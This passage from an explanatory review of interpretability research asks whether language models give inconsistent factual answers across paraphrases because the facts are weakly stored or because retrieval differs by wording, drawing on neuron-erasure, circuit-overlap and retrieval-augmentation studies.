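A stronger test is to erase the neurons found for one wording and see how the model then does on the other wordings. These are the results for Llama 3. Higher scores are better in the first three result columns, and the last column shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
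|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing one wording's neurons removed the answer in that wording about equally well for consistent and inconsistent facts, but for inconsistent facts it hardly affected the other wordings. Replacing the answer with a new one gave a similar result, with scores in the other wordings of 0.08 for inconsistent facts and 0.29 for consistent ones. Erasing every wording's neurons extended the effect across wordings but seriously damaged the model.

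This is better evidence for separate routes than the overlap score. If all wordings depended on the same few neurons and the method had just missed some of them, erasing the neurons found for one wording should also have impaired answers to the others. But it doesn't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording, because the erased neurons may only have helped turn a shared fact into an answer for that wording.

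#### The proposed role of attention

Chen and colleagues propose that attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, selects which neurons a wording activates. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a wording, the activity of that wording's neurons fell sharply, and the right answer became less likely. The activity of neurons found for other wordings, and of randomly chosen neurons, changed little. Strengthening the same scores affected the answer less, which they take as a sign that attention selects facts but doesn't store them.

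They use the term query localization for the combined idea that the neurons are tied to the wording of the query and that attention selects them. The attention results also have a simpler possible explanation. Attention carries information about the subject to the position where the model produces its answer, so suppressing attention would deprive any neuron that needs that information, whether or not attention had selected that neuron.

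Chen and colleagues speculate that models may be consistent on the facts they have learned well, which would link weak storage to scattered retrieval routes. The comparison between models doesn't support this, since Llama 3 presumably stores far more of these facts than GPT-2 but was inconsistent on more of them. But Llama 3 also has many more neurons, so a lower neuron overlap may mean little.

### Redundant neurons

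A model may also store the same fact in more than one set of neurons. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) searched multilingual versions of BERT and GPT for pairs of neurons where switching off either one barely changed the right answer's probability, but switching off both lowered it sharply. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons and argue that both neurons in a pair store the same fact. They tested only pairs to keep the search manageable.

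Redundancy could make answers more stable, because one neuron can substitute for the other. It could also make them less stable if each wording activates only one of the two. The 2023 paper doesn't test which neuron each wording activates.

The same pattern can arise without duplicate storage. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 8 in log-probability, and removing either of two neurons cuts that lead by 5, while removing both cuts it by 10. With both neurons intact, the right answer has a probability of 99.97%. This falls to 95% without one neuron and to 12% without both. Each neuron looks dispensable only because the probability was already close to its maximum, so the two could equally be parts of a single store.

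### Whether the neurons represent facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that these neurons may have little to do with facts. They used Dai and colleagues' method to look for grammar in BERT, and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Grammar was about as easy to locate as facts, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers.

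Switching off the neurons flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits facts by changing MLP weights. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

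This is a good reason not to treat a list of neurons as the location of a fact. It is a weaker objection to the idea of separate routes, because one would expect an edit to work for "toothache" and fail for "tooth pain" if the two phrases reached the answer in different ways.

High overlap can mislead too, because two wordings may share neurons that nearly every prompt uses. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh (2026, *Darkness Visible*) found eight neurons that ranked among the 20 highest-scoring ones for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, although the answers were as different as Paris and Jupiter. Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8 points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons regulate the output and don't hold facts. The study covers only one layer of a very small model.

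#### Low overlap may come from the method

To interpret a low overlap, a researcher needs to know how much the located parts change when the wording stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for circuits, which are sets of connected model components that produce a behaviour. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their connections. Circuits found from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of examples did. These tests had models judge texts, so the figures may not apply to factual recall.

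Chen and colleagues' overlap scores need the same kind of baseline. A researcher could locate the neurons again after a trivial change, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, and compare the neurons for unrelated facts. An overlap of 0.1 between wordings would be strong evidence that wording matters if trivial changes gave 0.8, but weak evidence if they gave 0.15.

Different wordings may also have more in common than lists of top neurons suggest. In one example from *Query Circuits* (2025), the circuits found for different phrasings of a question were limited to 500 connections each, and 66 connections appeared in all of them. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits found by the usual methods depend too much on the choice of prompts. They believe the gradients for paraphrases point in a few common directions spread over many components. However, they average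 the gradients over paraphrases before looking for those directions, so their method removes differences between wordings instead of measuring them.

### Where the wordings part ways

A model can fail to answer a prompt correctly because it doesn't recognise the subject, doesn't find the fact, or doesn't express the answer in a form that fits the prompt.

Models seem to recognize some subjects fairly robustly. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes early-layer neurons that act as access points to a person or thing, and tests them with aliases, misspellings and other languages. Not every subject has such neurons.

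Some failures arise in a model's later layers. Yu and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In their example, the later layers gave the right answer increasing probability when the model received the original question, but shifted towards the wrong answer when it received the reworded one. The wordings that caused errors were not noticeably longer or more complex than the others. A late shift is consistent with both unstable retrieval and weak storage, because a wrong answer could also overtake a weakly stored fact in the last few layers.

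*Paths Not Taken* (2025) gives a clearer example of a model finding a fact but failing to output it, though across languages rather than paraphrases. When asked a factual question in another language, the model often formed the right answer in English around layer 21 and then failed to translate it. It answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly, but translated 56.1% of the same answers correctly when asked only to translate them. Weak storage is an unlikely explanation for the errors where the model had already formed the right answer in English.

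### What supplied text changes

If weak storage causes inconsistency, giving the model a text containing the fact should help however the question is worded. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* with Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering.

They first corrected ParaRel, which contained some questions with two different keys. For example, it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. Removing these and other duplicates left 21,830 facts in 30 relations. The table shows how often two wordings got the same answer, and how often the model was right with the original template:

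| Model | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 65B | 71% | 75% |
| Atlas, without passages | 60% | 41% |
| Atlas, passages looked up for each wording | 74% | 80% |
| Atlas, same relevant passages for all wordings | 79% | 80% |
| Atlas, same passages about another subject | 61% | 42% |
| Atlas, same random passages | 58% | 42% |

Atlas, with 330 million parameters, was more consistent than a Llama model with 65 billion. Irrelevant passages lowered its consistency to about the level it had with no passages. The benefit therefore came from the passages' content, not just from giving every paraphrase the same text.

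Scale helped too, but a ninefold increase in Llama's size raised consistency by only four points. Some gain would be expected if weak storage caused the inconsistency, since larger models store facts better. But larger models have probably also learned to handle more wordings, so the gain isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

The 79% is more informative because all wordings of a fact came with the same relevant passages, yet about a fifth of the pairs still got different answers. Weak storage can't easily explain disagreement about information the model was just given, although some of the passages may not have contained the answer. The test itself caused some of the remaining disagreement. Hagström and colleagues found that consistency was lower when a template produced awkward sentences, such as "died at Edinburgh", or when the options included both Glasgow and Scotland.

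Wording can also determine whether a model uses the supplied text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models passages that contradicted what they had learned. In the most extreme case, rephrasing the question shifted a model's rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. A model that switches between two available answers in this way has a retrieval problem, however strong its memory is.

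### Deciding fact by fact

Neither account has to explain every error. A model may have stored an obscure musician's birthplace weakly and the capital of Australia well, and still fail to name Canberra when a prompt ends in an unfamiliar way. These tests could sort the facts:

| Test | Result that suggests weak storage | Result that suggests a failed route |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each wording many times | The right answer is a close contender in most wordings | It nearly always wins in some wordings and nearly never in others |
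| Make trivial changes to a failing wording | It sometimes succeeds | It keeps failing |
| Train on the fact in one wording | Other wordings improve too | Other wordings still fail |
| Train on the failing wording with other facts | Little changes | The fact becomes retrievable |
| Insert a hidden state from another fact's successful wording | Little changes | The right answer appears |

Jang and colleagues' results fall in the last column in all five rows, at least for their small models and the prompts that ended in a colon. Nobody seems to have run the full set of tests on facts that a large model learned in its original training. Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in such models, but these don't settle the question, because a passage that leads up to the answer could either strengthen a weakly stored fact or give the model a better way to retrieve it.

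Ordinary training data also make the two causes hard to separate. A fact that appears often usually appears in many different sentences, so the model gets more training both in storing it and in retrieving it from different wordings. Rare facts get little of either kind of training. Jang and colleagues could separate the two causes because they controlled how often and in what form each fact appeared in their models' training data.
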